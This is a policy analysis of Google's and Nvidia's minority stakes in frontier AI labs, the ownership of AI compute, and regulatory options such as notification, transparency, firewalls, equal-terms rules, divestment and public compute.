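| Apple | 46 | 2 | 48 |

Much of Google's lead comes from Google for Startups, which runs accelerators and gives grants. The programme accounted for 57.8% of Google's investments from 2015 to 2024. If that share applied to all of the dated investments, excluding the programme would leave Google with about 2,160, not many more than Microsoft's 1,965. Microsoft's total also includes start-up programmes, so Google would probably still be ahead if both companies' programmes were excluded, but by much less than in the table.

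The count also includes Google.org, the company's charitable arm, and a fund that gave grants to news publishers, so a newspaper that received a grant could be counted alongside Anthropic. Blankertz and colleagues write of almost 6,000 companies, but their table counts investment records. Venture funds often back the same company several times, so the number of companies is lower unless the researchers removed the repeats.

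The count is too low in another respect, because nobody has published how many start-ups received only free Google cloud credits. The paper therefore calls its figures a lower bound on the number of start-ups that depend directly on Google's support. "Depend" overstates the relationship, since a start-up with $100,000 of credits can move to another cloud when they run out, unless it has built its product around Google's tools.

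Accelerators can still give Google some influence. According to the paper, they let Google see new ideas early and help shape founders' business plans. But the count can't show how often this happens, because it omits the size of each stake, the votes attached to it and how much the start-up spends with Google. It also doesn't separate AI companies from the rest.

Bloomberg's data covers larger deals, so it better shows how many substantial investments Google makes. By its count, Google's venture fund, GV, made 46 deals in the first half of 2025, ranking eighth in the world. That is about 90 a year, or roughly a seventh of the PitchBook figure. Google's Anthropic shares alone were worth about $147 billion at the listing price, more than its stakes in thousands of other companies combined.

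The authors also argue that competition authorities have repeatedly underestimated Google's power over businesses at other stages of its supply chain. Their main example is DoubleClick, an advertising-technology company that Google bought after American and European authorities cleared the deal. In 2008 the European Commission concluded that Google most likely had no incentive to shut out rivals, but in September 2025 it fined Google €2.95 billion for favouring its own advertising services.

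In the DoubleClick case, Blankertz and colleagues blame economic models that test whether shutting out a rival would be profitable. Break-even calculations for minority stakes are models of this kind, so the case is a good reason not to rely on them alone. But Google owned all of DoubleClick, so the case is little guide to start-ups in which Google owns 5% or nothing.

### What Nvidia owns and why the total grew

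Nvidia reports its holdings in dollars, which meassure its financial interest better than a count of deals does. On October 25, 2026, it had $44.2 billion of marketable equity securities, which include its shares in listed companies, and $65.5 billion of non-marketable securities, mostly stakes in private companies. webindia123's *NVIDIA's investments in other companies surge to USD 109.7 billion, revenue doubles* (2026) adds the two figures to get the total in its title.

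*Nvidia AI Investments Reach $99 Billion in 2026* (Hart, 2026), an article on a small AI news site, gives a widely repeated earlier figure of $99 billion for Nvidia's portfolio on July 26, 2026, up from roughly $7 billion a year earlier. The $99 billion figure is correct. The two lines that webindia123 added together came to $93.9 billion at that date, and Nvidia held another $5.0 billion of listed shares under "other assets" because it couldn't sell some of them until as late as December 2027, making about $99 billion in total.

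The July 2025 figure is harder to confirm but plausible. Nvidia's private holdings were then worth about $3.5 billion before any increases in value, so listed shares would have had to make up most of the rest.

Hart also writes that the speed of this "capital deployment" is changing how the AI industry gets its money. But much of the growth came from rising share prices, not from new money. At the end of January 2026 Nvidia held $17.7 billion of listed shares, and edgar.tools' *Non-marketable Equity Securities* (2026), an extract from its annual report, gives $22.3 billion for private companies. The next six months account for the rest:

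| Change in Nvidia's portfolio | Amount |
|---|---|
| Value on January 25, 2026 | $40.0 billion |
| Shares bought | + $42.4 billion |
| Shares sold | − $7.2 billion |
| Net gains | + $23.7 billion |
| Value on July 26, 2026 | $98.9 billion |

About 60% of the increase came from purchases minus sales, and the other 40% came from gains. In the next quarter, Nvidia bought another $15.7 billion of shares and made only $1.8 billion of gains, so nearly all of the growth came from new purchases. Over the nine months, it spent almost as much on other companies' shares as on buying back its own, which cost $61.2 billion according to Osmonbekov.

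These totals exclude pledges Nvidia has not yet paid, such as the $25 billion outstanding in July. Some accounts of Nvidia's spending add pledges to the value of its portfolio, which mixes money it may never pay with shares it already owns.

Nvidia generally keeps a private stake on its books at cost until a comparable sale provides a new price. The total can therefore lag behind the market, and can stay too high after a fall if no one is trading the shares. Nvidia also couldn't have sold the whole portfolio quickly, because $36.9 billion of the listed shares it held were under short-term sale restrictions in July.

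### How much went to labs, clouds and suppliers

Hart quotes Colette Kress as saying that Nvidia had invested "nearly $50 billion in the frontier AI labs". That is about half of the July total, and her remark is the best public indication of where the money went.

Kress's figure probably includes some money that Nvidia had not paid by July 26. Nvidia added a net $48.4 billion to its investments in private companies over the preceding 18 months, including companies that aren't labs. It announced its investment in Safe Superintelligence the day after the quarter ended, which may explain part of the difference between the two figures. But the labs' shares have risen in value since Nvidia bought them, which would make the labs a larger part of the portfolio. Half is therefore a reasonable but rough estimate of the labs' portion.

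| Type of company | Known investment | Compared with the July total |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier labs | Nearly $50 billion | About 50% |
| AI clouds | $2 billion each in CoreWeave and Nebius in early 2026 | 4% at cost |
| Firms that finance AI infrastructure | $3.3 billion in holdings that Nvidia accounts for separately from ordinary stakes | 3% |
| Suppliers and chip partners | $3.5 billion of MediaTek's convertible bonds, bought in August, plus stakes in optical-networking firms | MediaTek came after July |

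The remaining 40% or so consists of gains, older stakes and companies in other fields. Investments in suppliers may grow, since Kress told analysts that suppliers trying to expand might need "assistance in terms of capital", according to Osmonbekov.

The small figure for AI clouds understates Nvidia's support for them, which comes mainly through rental promises and lease guarantees. Nvidia's guarantees for all customers total $118 billion, more than its entire share portfolio is worth, so counting only shareholdings would miss much of what ties customers to its chips.

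### Who owns the world's AI chips

The research group Epoch AI has estimated who owns the computing power of the leading AI chips. It measures computing power in H100-equivalents, based on Nvidia's widely used H100 GPU, so a chip with twice the computing power of an H100 counts as two. The data covers chips made by Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon and Huawei.

Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* puts Google first, with around 25% of all compute sold since 2022. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of this compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. About three quarters of Google's compute comes from TPUs, while the other four rely mainly on Nvidia.

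Google-owned TPUs therefore made up roughly 19% of the world's AI compute. Nvidia's share must have been less than the remaining 81% or so, because that also includes chips from Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Estimates that give Nvidia more than 80% of the AI chip market usually measure sales in dollars, so they leave out most TPUs, which Google built for itself.

These are estimates, because Nvidia doesn't publish how many chips each customer buys. Nvidia has said its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to divide that revenue among the large cloud companies, then checks the result against each company's capital spending and makes small adjustments, such as raising Meta's share for the most recent year.

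A mistake in this step would change the results noticeably. If Nvidia's chips provided 65% of the world's compute and the estimate of the five companies' share of those chips was off by five percentage points, the estimate of their share of all compute would be off by about three points. Elsewhere, Epoch AI says the five control about two-thirds of the world's compute, up from around 60% at the start of 2024. The two versions disagree on the level but show a similar increase, so the increase is the safer finding.

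It may not have continued in 2026. secwatch.observer reports that Nvidia's quarterly sales to AI clouds, industry and other businesses rose 195% in the year to October, to $47.5 billion, while its sales to the largest cloud companies were $60.1 billion. By implication, the largest clouds' share of its data-centre sales fell from about 69% to 56%. The faster-growing group includes the AI clouds that Nvidia supports with investments and guarantees, but also many buyers that it doesn't finance.

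According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, most frontier developers don't own the chips they train and run their models on. Google's 25% therefore includes machines that Anthropic rents, and OpenAI's large computing capacity is counted under its cloud providers. In September 2026, Epoch began publishing separate estimates of the compute that five leading developers use (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026).

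Ownership still matters a great deal for control of compute. Google can decide who uses about a quarter of the world's AI compute, within the limits of its contracts. Nvidia designed a much larger share, but its control over those chips was limited to choosing who bought them. Its shares in CoreWeave and Nebius give it an interest in part of the 29% of AI compute that the five largest owners don't hold. Nvidia's power over compute comes mainly from deciding where new chips go, which it could do without owning shares in any company.

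Selling TPUs to other companies will make Google's position more like Nvidia's. If Oracle and OpenAI buy large numbers of TPUs, the share of computing power Google owns could fall even as more of the world's AI runs on chips it designed.

### What happened to other start-ups with corporate investors

For decades, economists and management researchers have studied corporate venture capital, which is investment in start-ups by companies whose main business is something else. Most of their data comes from before 2010 and from investments of a few million dollars. It covers many more companies than the AI cases do, over a long enough period to show how those companies turned out.

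Start-ups with corporate investors tend to produce more patents than those with only independent venture capital. Chemmanur, Loutskina and Tian (2014), in *Corporate Venture Capital, Value Creation, and Innovation*, studied American companies that went public between 1980 and 2004. Those with at least one corporate investor had about 27% more patents in the three years before listing and about 45% more in the four years from listing. The companies with corporate investors were also younger and less profitable, so these investors had not simply picked the safest companies.

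The difference remained when the researchers matched similar companies and looked at changes over time. They attributed it partly to corporate investors' greater knowledge of the industry and partly to their greater patience with failure. But matching can't remove every difference, and a company with a large patent department may encourage start-ups to patent inventions they would otherwise keep secret.

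This result is a better guide to small start-ups backed by GV or Nvidia's venture arm than to OpenAI or Anthropic. AI labs keep many of their methods secret, so patents are a poor measure of how innovative they are. The start-ups in the study also rarely needed money to buy large amounts of a scarce input, whereas AI labs need it for computing power. If a lab receives $10 billion and then builds a better model, the extra computing power it bought may be the whole explanation.

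Corporate investors sometimes buy the start-ups they fund, but they don't seem to do it well. In *Corporate venture capital and the returns to acquiring portfolio companies*, Benson and Ziedonis (2010) followed 61 large corporate investors from 1987 to 2003. One in five of the start-ups they bought came from their own venture portfolios. On average, these purchases reduced the value of the buyers' shares, while their purchases of other start-ups did not. The researchers suspected that the managers involved were overconfident or had conflicts of interest.

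Even if a fifth of the companies an investor buys are start-ups it funded, it may have bought a much smaller share of all the start-ups it funded. For example, a company that funds 200 start-ups and buys 50 companies, including 10 it funded, has bought only 5% of the start-ups it funded. Google's figures are more extreme. Even if all three companies it acquired in 2024 had come from its portfolio, they would equal less than half a percent of the number of investments it made that year. Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face is therefore unusual, and a minority investment is a poor predictor of a takeover.

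There is stronger evidence that investors learn from start-ups than that they steal from them. *When do incumbents learn from entrepreneurial ventures?* (Dushnitsky and Lenox, 2005) used about two decades of data on American public companies and found that those that increased their venture investments later filed more patents. The additional patents could reflect legitimate collaboration, copied ideas, or a general push into new technology that increased both investments and patents.

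Dushnitsky and Shaver (2009), in *Limitations to interorganizational knowledge acquisition*, examined 1,646 start-ups funded in the 1990s. Companies were less likely to invest in start-ups from their own industry where the law protected inventions poorly, apparently because founders feared that these investors would copy their ideas. Companies were more likely to invest in such start-ups where protection was strong.

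AI labs are closer to the weakly protected group, because a training method can be hard to patent and easy to imitate once explained. On this evidence, a lab should avoid investors that build competing models. Anthropic took Google's money anyway, and *Swimming with Sharks* (2008), by Katila, Rosenberger and Eisenhardt, suggests why. In five American technology industries over 25 years, start-ups accepted risky corporate partners when they needed money or manufacturing capacity that established companies could best provide. They were also more willing to do so when secrecy or timing could protect their ideas.

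AI labs now need computing power as the start-ups in that study needed factories. A start-up could protect its product by finishing it before showing it to a manufacturer. But a lab uses its supplier's chips throughout development, so it is less able to protect itself this way and has to rely more on confidentiality terms.

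## Rules that governments could apply to minority stakes

A lab may not get strict confidentiality terms from its chip supplier, because it can't easily replace that supplier. Governments could write some of these terms into law. They could also require companies to disclose more about the deals, limit who may own shares in a lab, or pay for computing power themselves. For AI labs, most of these rules are still proposals, though authorities have imposed similar conditions in other industries.

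### Where the EU, UK and US stand

The European Union took the largest steps in 2026. On December 8, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure became the first cloud services covered by the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which sets rules for the largest digital platforms, or "gatekeepers". *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud* (Kirkwood, 2026) reports that the two services have six months to comply and face fines of up to 10% of global turnover if they don't. They must let customers transfer data continuously and switch between the software services offered on their clouds.

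The decision leaves out Google Cloud, which has about 14% of the world market, compared with 28% for Amazon and 21% for Microsoft. Amazon said it would appeal, and Microsoft complained that Google was left out (Faisal 2026, *EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers*). Nvidia isn't a gatekeeper for any service. The new duties would do little to help a lab, because code written for one company's chips is harder to move than data, and a lab that left would still owe the minimum spending it had committed to.

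More rules may follow, since the European Commission is still examining whether the DMA suits cloud computing. In April its *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) concluded that the law did not need revising but that its application to AI and cloud needed particular attention. Perkins Coie's *The European Commission's First Review of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) says the Commission may make "targeted changes" to the cloud duties without a new law. Some companies and groups told the Commission not to intervene in AI, which they considered highly competitive, according to Slaughter and May's *Digital Markets Act cloud services and AI in focus* (2026).

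The Commission also adopted new merger guidelines, which apply to deals notified after January 1, 2027 (EUbusiness, *EU revises merger guidelines to reflect changing global realities*, 2026). Under the April draft, a minority stake of more than 5% could by itself support a finding of harm (Houthoff, *Unpacking the EU's Draft Revised Merger Guidelines*, 2026). EUbusiness doesn't list minority stakes among the main changes in the final version, so the 5% threshold may have changed.

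Even the draft guidelines would not have let the Commission review Google's stake in Anthropic, because they only explain how it judges deals that already count as mergers. If Nvidia bought a lab outright, for example, the Commission could consider Nvidia's stakes in that lab's competitors.

Britain has concentrated on the cloud companies too. In July 2025 a CMA inquiry recommended that the authority consider special conduct rules for Amazon and Microsoft, and the CMA has since announced an investigation into Microsoft. The government has also promised to make the "material influence" test for minority stakes more predictable. That would help investors but could make the test harder to apply to a lab that depends on its supplier in an unusual way.

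The United States is relying on investigations of individual deals, including Nvidia's. In July 2025 the White House told the FTC to make sure investigations begun under President Biden did not unduly burden AI innovation, which makes broad new rules from the agency unlikely.

### Notice before a supplier buys shares

In 2014 the European Commission proposed that companies notify it before buying a minority stake that could significantly affect competition. The notice would have described the deal, the size of the stake and the companies' turnover, according to legalblog.ie's *Guidelines on Mergers [EU]*. The EU never adopted the plan. In 2025 the US Justice Department made a similar proposal for Google alone, and a judge rejected it.

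A narrower rule could cover any company that supplies chips or cloud capacity and invests more than $100 million in a frontier lab. It would have to count non-voting shares and convertible notes, or it would not cover Google's investments in Anthropic.

Such a rule would have covered Google's $10 billion share purchase in spring 2026. American officials would have received the share agreement and the supply contract together, before Google paid. They could have asked whether anyone else had offered Anthropic computing capacity, and whether Google's offer depended on the share purchase. Both questions will be harder to answer years later.

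In this case, a 30-day wait would have cost only about $41 million at 5% interest, or 0.4% of the $10 billion investment. A start-up about to run out of money could suffer much more from the delay, so the rule would need a fast procedure for emergencies.

Google and Nvidia are known to have made only about ten investments in 2026 that would require a filing. Google makes more than 600 investments a year, so critics could reasonably worry about the number of filings, but nearly all of those investments are small or go to companies that aren't frontier labs. Gatekeepers already report their acquisitions under the DMA (The Brussels Times, *EU Digital Markets Act ramps up investigations into cloud and search practices*, 2026), but that duty covers changes of control, so it wouldn't apply to these stakes.

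Requiring companies to notify an authority of minority stakes would give it information but no new power to act. The requirement would therefore be more useful in the US, where the government can already challenge a stake of any size, than in the EU.

### Publishing the terms of supply

In *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, Marciniak (2026) argues that competition law alone can't protect people who depend on a few AI companies, and calls for more transparency, among other measures. Governments could apply transparency to supply contracts by requiring large compute suppliers to publish any exclusivity terms, the customer's delivery priority and minimum spending, and each side's right to end the contract.

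Publication would show whether Thinking Machines Lab's plan to install a gigawatt of Nvidia systems is binding, and whether Nvidia's investment depends on it. Anyone could then judge, without waiting years for the lab to list its shares, whether it is free to buy AMD's chips.

Publishing contracts could also raise prices. In 1993 Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices that individual buyers paid for ready-mixed concrete, to encourage competition. Prices rose by 15% to 20% within a year, and economists concluded that publication had helped sellers avoid undercutting each other. Google, Amazon and Microsoft could use published contracts in the same way.

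Authorities could largely avoid this problem by keeping prices secret and delaying publication of the other figures. For example, a supplier might publish exclusivity and exit terms at once, but minimum spending only after a year. Anthropic disclosed its minimum spending on three competing clouds in its prospectus and blacked out Broadcom's prices, which shows that a lab can reveal a lot and still raise money.

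### Keeping a lab's plans from its competitors

FTC staff warned in 2025 that a cloud company might use a partner's confidential information to improve its own products. They did not propose a rule, but American authorities have required safeguards against this in mergers. In 2018, for example, the FTC let the defence company Northrop Grumman buy a maker of rocket motors on condition that it supply rival missile makers on equal terms and keep their confidential information from its own missile teams.

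A similar barrier at Google would separate the engineers who help run Claude on TPUs from those who build Gemini. It would also stop Google's sales staff from seeing which cloud customers buy Claude and how much they spend. Google would log who opened Anthropic's files, make engineers who had worked on Claude wait before moving to the Gemini team, and pay an outside auditor to check the logs and the waiting periods.

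Such a barrier would also block the sharing of some harmless knowledge. An engineer who found a faster way to run Claude on a TPU might not be allowed to use it for Gemini, even if the improvement concerned only the chip. Google could reduce this problem by separating general knowledge about its hardware from Anthropic's methods, though the two would sometimes be hard to tell apart.

The law firm Freshfields (2026) argues that EU cartel law already covers information leaks through minority stakes. The best evidence is the European Commission's case against the food-delivery company Delivery Hero, whose 15% stake in its competitor Glovo helped the two exchange sensitive information, divide markets and agree not to hire each other's staff. The fine was €329 million (Arslan and Loupa, 2026, *EC Publishes 2025 Competition Policy Report*).

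But the fine came in June 2025, about three years after the conduct ended. A lab could lose its lead over Gemini in months, and a fine paid to the EU wouldn't restore it. Cartel law also requires some coordination between companies, whereas a supplier can learn about a lab's plans by filling the lab's chip orders.

Even with a barrier, people would remember what they had learned, and Google's chief executive would still oversee both the cloud business and Gemini. The rule would therefore work best if Anthropic shared less with Google. Google's top managers need to know how many chips a customer wants and when, but not how it trains its models.

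### Equal terms for chips and cloud capacity

Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, two American law professors, have proposed regulating parts of the AI industry like railways or telephone networks, including by banning discrimination between customers. Under such a ban, a supplier would have to offer all customers the same price for the same volume and commitment. In a shortage, it would fill orders by a published rule, based for instance on order date and advance payment.

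US senators passed the GAIN AI Act in October 2025, but Congress left it out of the final defence bill that December. The act would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before selling advanced chips to China and certain other countries, but it would not have stopped Nvidia from favouring American labs in which it owned shares.

An equal-terms rule would change Google's business most if it covered Google's own use of TPUs. Anthropic would then get the same priority as Gemini, but Google might order fewer chips. For example, if Google spent $10 billion on chips that would earn $14 billion running Gemini or $11 billion in rent, having to rent out half of them would cut its profit from $4 billion to $2.5 billion.

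A duty that covered only outside customers would avoid most of this loss. Google could still keep TPUs for Gemini, but it couldn't use its Anthropic shares as a reason to put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI. Nvidia has already promised to treat its customers this way, so an enforceable duty should add little burden if it keeps that promise.

Enforcement would be difficult because two labs rarely want the same chips on the same date in the same data centre. Northrop's main customer, the US military, could notice if a competitor's rocket motors arrived late. Nobody outside Nvidia can track AI chip deliveries in a similar way, so a regulator would need regular access to its order book. The CMA had doubts about promises of this kind in 2021, when it rejected Nvidia's offer to settle concerns about its planned purchase of the chip designer Arm.

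### Banning suppliers from owning shares

In 2024 the US Justice Department proposed a ban that would have made Google sell its Anthropic shares, but it dropped the proposal a few months later. Narechania and Sitaraman support a broader separation between companies that run essential AI infrastructure and those that depend on it. Authorities sometimes require a shareholder to sell. In 2025 the European Commission let the investment company Prosus buy Just Eat Takeaway only if it greatly reduced its 27.4% stake in Delivery Hero, a competitor of Just Eat Takeaway.

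If a ban took effect now, Google would have to sell Anthropic shares worth about $147 billion at the listing price. Selling them over three years, at about $4 billion a month, should lower the share price much less than a sudden sale would. The ban would end Google's financial interest in Anthropic, but Anthropic would remain almost as dependent on Google as before because it would still owe Google its minimum payments and run much of its work on TPUs.

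A forced sale of Google's stake could make Anthropic less secure, because Google would lose a financial reason not to harm it. Before ordering a sale, a government should therefore check that the supply contract guarantees delivery.

A ban on stakes in AI labs by all suppliers of computing power would also remove a source of money for new labs such as Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab. A ban limited to close competitors would allow Nvidia's investments in these labs and still cover Google's stake in Anthropic.

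Governments could also cap the size of a stake, but a cap based only on percentages would miss some of the largest financial ties to companies as valuable as these labs. Freshfields wanted the EU to raise its draft threshold from 5% to 10%, partly because the Commission had let Prosus keep just under 10% of Delivery Hero. Either threshold would cover Google's 13.4% of Anthropic but not Nvidia's stake of about 3.5% in OpenAI. Nvidia paid $30 billion for that stake and guarantees up to $105 billion of OpenAI's lease and power payments.

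### Public investment and public compute

Governments can offer labs another source of money and chips instead of restricting private investors. The UK launched its £500 million Sovereign AI Fund in April 2026 to invest in British AI companies and reduce the country's reliance on foreign technology. It usually invests £1 million to £10 million in each company. It can also provide up to 1 million GPU hours on public supercomputers and help with visas for foreign staff.

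By July the fund had invested in four companies, including Ineffable Intelligence, the London lab that Google and Nvidia also back. Its usual maximum of £10 million, or about $13.5 million, would be just over 1% of Ineffable's $1.1 billion funding round. Venture capitalists have called the whole fund a "drop in the ocean", and it does look small beside the private deals:

| Private investment | Amount | Compared with the £500 million fund (about $675 million) |
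|---|---|---|
| Nvidia in Ineffable Intelligence, as reported | At least $250 million | More than a third |
| Nvidia in Safe Superintelligence, as reported | About $5 billion | 7 times |
| Google in Anthropic during 2026 | About $30 billion | 44 times |
| Nvidia's share purchases in nine months | $58.1 billion | 86 times |

The offer of computing power is also modest by a frontier lab's standards. A million GPU hours is enough to run 114 GPUs for a year. Safe Superintelligence could rent about 44,000 GPUs with its new money, which would use up that allowance in 23 hours.

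The government has since added £140 million, mainly for robotics and for buying AI services from British companies. A separate £282 million grant programme funds shared resources such as datasets and automated laboratories. All of this money would pay for less than a twentieth of a gigawatt of Nvidia's chips, so Britain can't replace Google and Nvidia as Ineffable's backers at this scale.

A larger public programme would still buy many of its chips from the same companies. Isambard-AI, Britain's most powerful public AI computer, has about 5,400 Nvidia chips. The EU plans "AI gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each, but Google rented slightly more than that from SpaceX just to cover a temporary shortage.

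Public compute looks like better value for research that companies have little reason to fund. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, warns that universities that depend on companies' models or cloud credits may gradually favour questions that suit those companies over independent replication and safety testing. A few hundred GPUs can support useful replication and safety testing, though they can't train a competitor to Claude.

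Public ownership also creates a conflict of interest. The British government now owns part of Ineffable alongside Google and Nvidia, and its competition authority might have to decide whether the two companies have too much influence over the lab. Publishing the fund's investment terms would make it easier to see whether the government was protecting its shares.

### Could a supplier influence safety decisions?

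A lab that depends on one company for chips may be swayed by that company's views on a planned release. A supplier that wants revenue could press the lab to release a model early, while one that fears being blamed for an accident could insist on more testing. Competition law does little to limit either kind of pressure unless the supplier uses it to weaken a rival.

The best-documented examples involve Microsoft, which was OpenAI's largest investor and its cloud provider. The two companies had a joint board that was supposed to review new models for safety before release. Microsoft acknowledged in 2024 that it had tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing search users without that review. Microsoft had access to the model and could release it without persuading OpenAI.

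In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Microsoft had no board seat, but it offered to hire Altman and any employees who wanted to follow. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to accept, and Altman returned within five days. The episode is evidence that a supplier without votes can have great influence. It is weaker evidence that a supplier will use this influence to speed up releases, because the board had complained about Altman's honesty, not about a particular model.

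Contracts can put pressure on a lab to release models sooner, even if the supplier never asks for anything. Anthropic's commitments cost it an average of about $5.9 billion a month in the year to September 2027, even if it postpones a model, and part of its financing from Google depends on revenue targets. Anthropic has enough cash to delay a release, but a younger lab with similar commitments and little revenue might not.

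There is less evidence of suppliers insisting on safeguards. There is no public case of Google or Nvidia making a lab add a safeguard or bring forward a release. Cloud companies can enforce conditions, as Amazon did in January 2021 when it stopped hosting the social network Parler over posts that encouraged violence, which took Parler offline for about a month. But Parler was a small customer, while Google would risk about $16.5 billion a year by cutting off Anthropic.

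Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and other researchers argued in 2024 that governments can regulate computing power more easily than data or algorithms. Large data centres are hard to hide, officials can count the chips in them, and only a few companies supply those chips. Five companies own around 70% of the world's AI compute, so a regulator could learn about most very large training runs by requiring reports from those five and a few others.

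Governments have already based AI rules on computing power. American export controls on AI chips work largely because so few companies design the chips. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, though President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. These examples don't show that the rules have made AI safer. They also give no reason to welcome suppliers' stakes in labs, because a cloud provider can report a training run without owning shares in the customer.

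In the paper on human rights, Marciniak argues that a company's market power can become "private governance" when its contracts and technical choices set terms that others can't negotiate. The risk is greatest when the service is important, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and nobody can effectively review them. Google's supply of TPUs to Anthropic meets the first condition and largely meets the second and third. Anthropic can sue over a broken contract, but it would have little recourse if Google gave it a worse place in the queue for future chips.

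Some evidence suggests that concentration also weakens outside scrutiny. Marciniak's other paper cites Ahmed and Wahed's study of 171,394 computer-science papers, which found that large technology companies and elite universities became more prominent in research as deep learning spread. Unequal access to computing power was an important reason. If fewer independent researchers can work with the largest models, fewer people can check a lab's safety claims. But the study measured who published research, so it doesn't show whether suppliers change labs' decisions about safety.

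When computing power is concentrated, regulators and suppliers can control labs in much the same way, by restricting access to it. A regulator's order would normally apply to every lab and be open to appeal, while a supplier could impose conditions only on a competitor. If governments want suppliers to enforce safeguards, they should therefore write the conditions themselves and apply them to Gemini as well as Claude. An equal-terms rule would also need an exception so that a supplier could lawfully refuse chips to a lab that had failed a required safety test.
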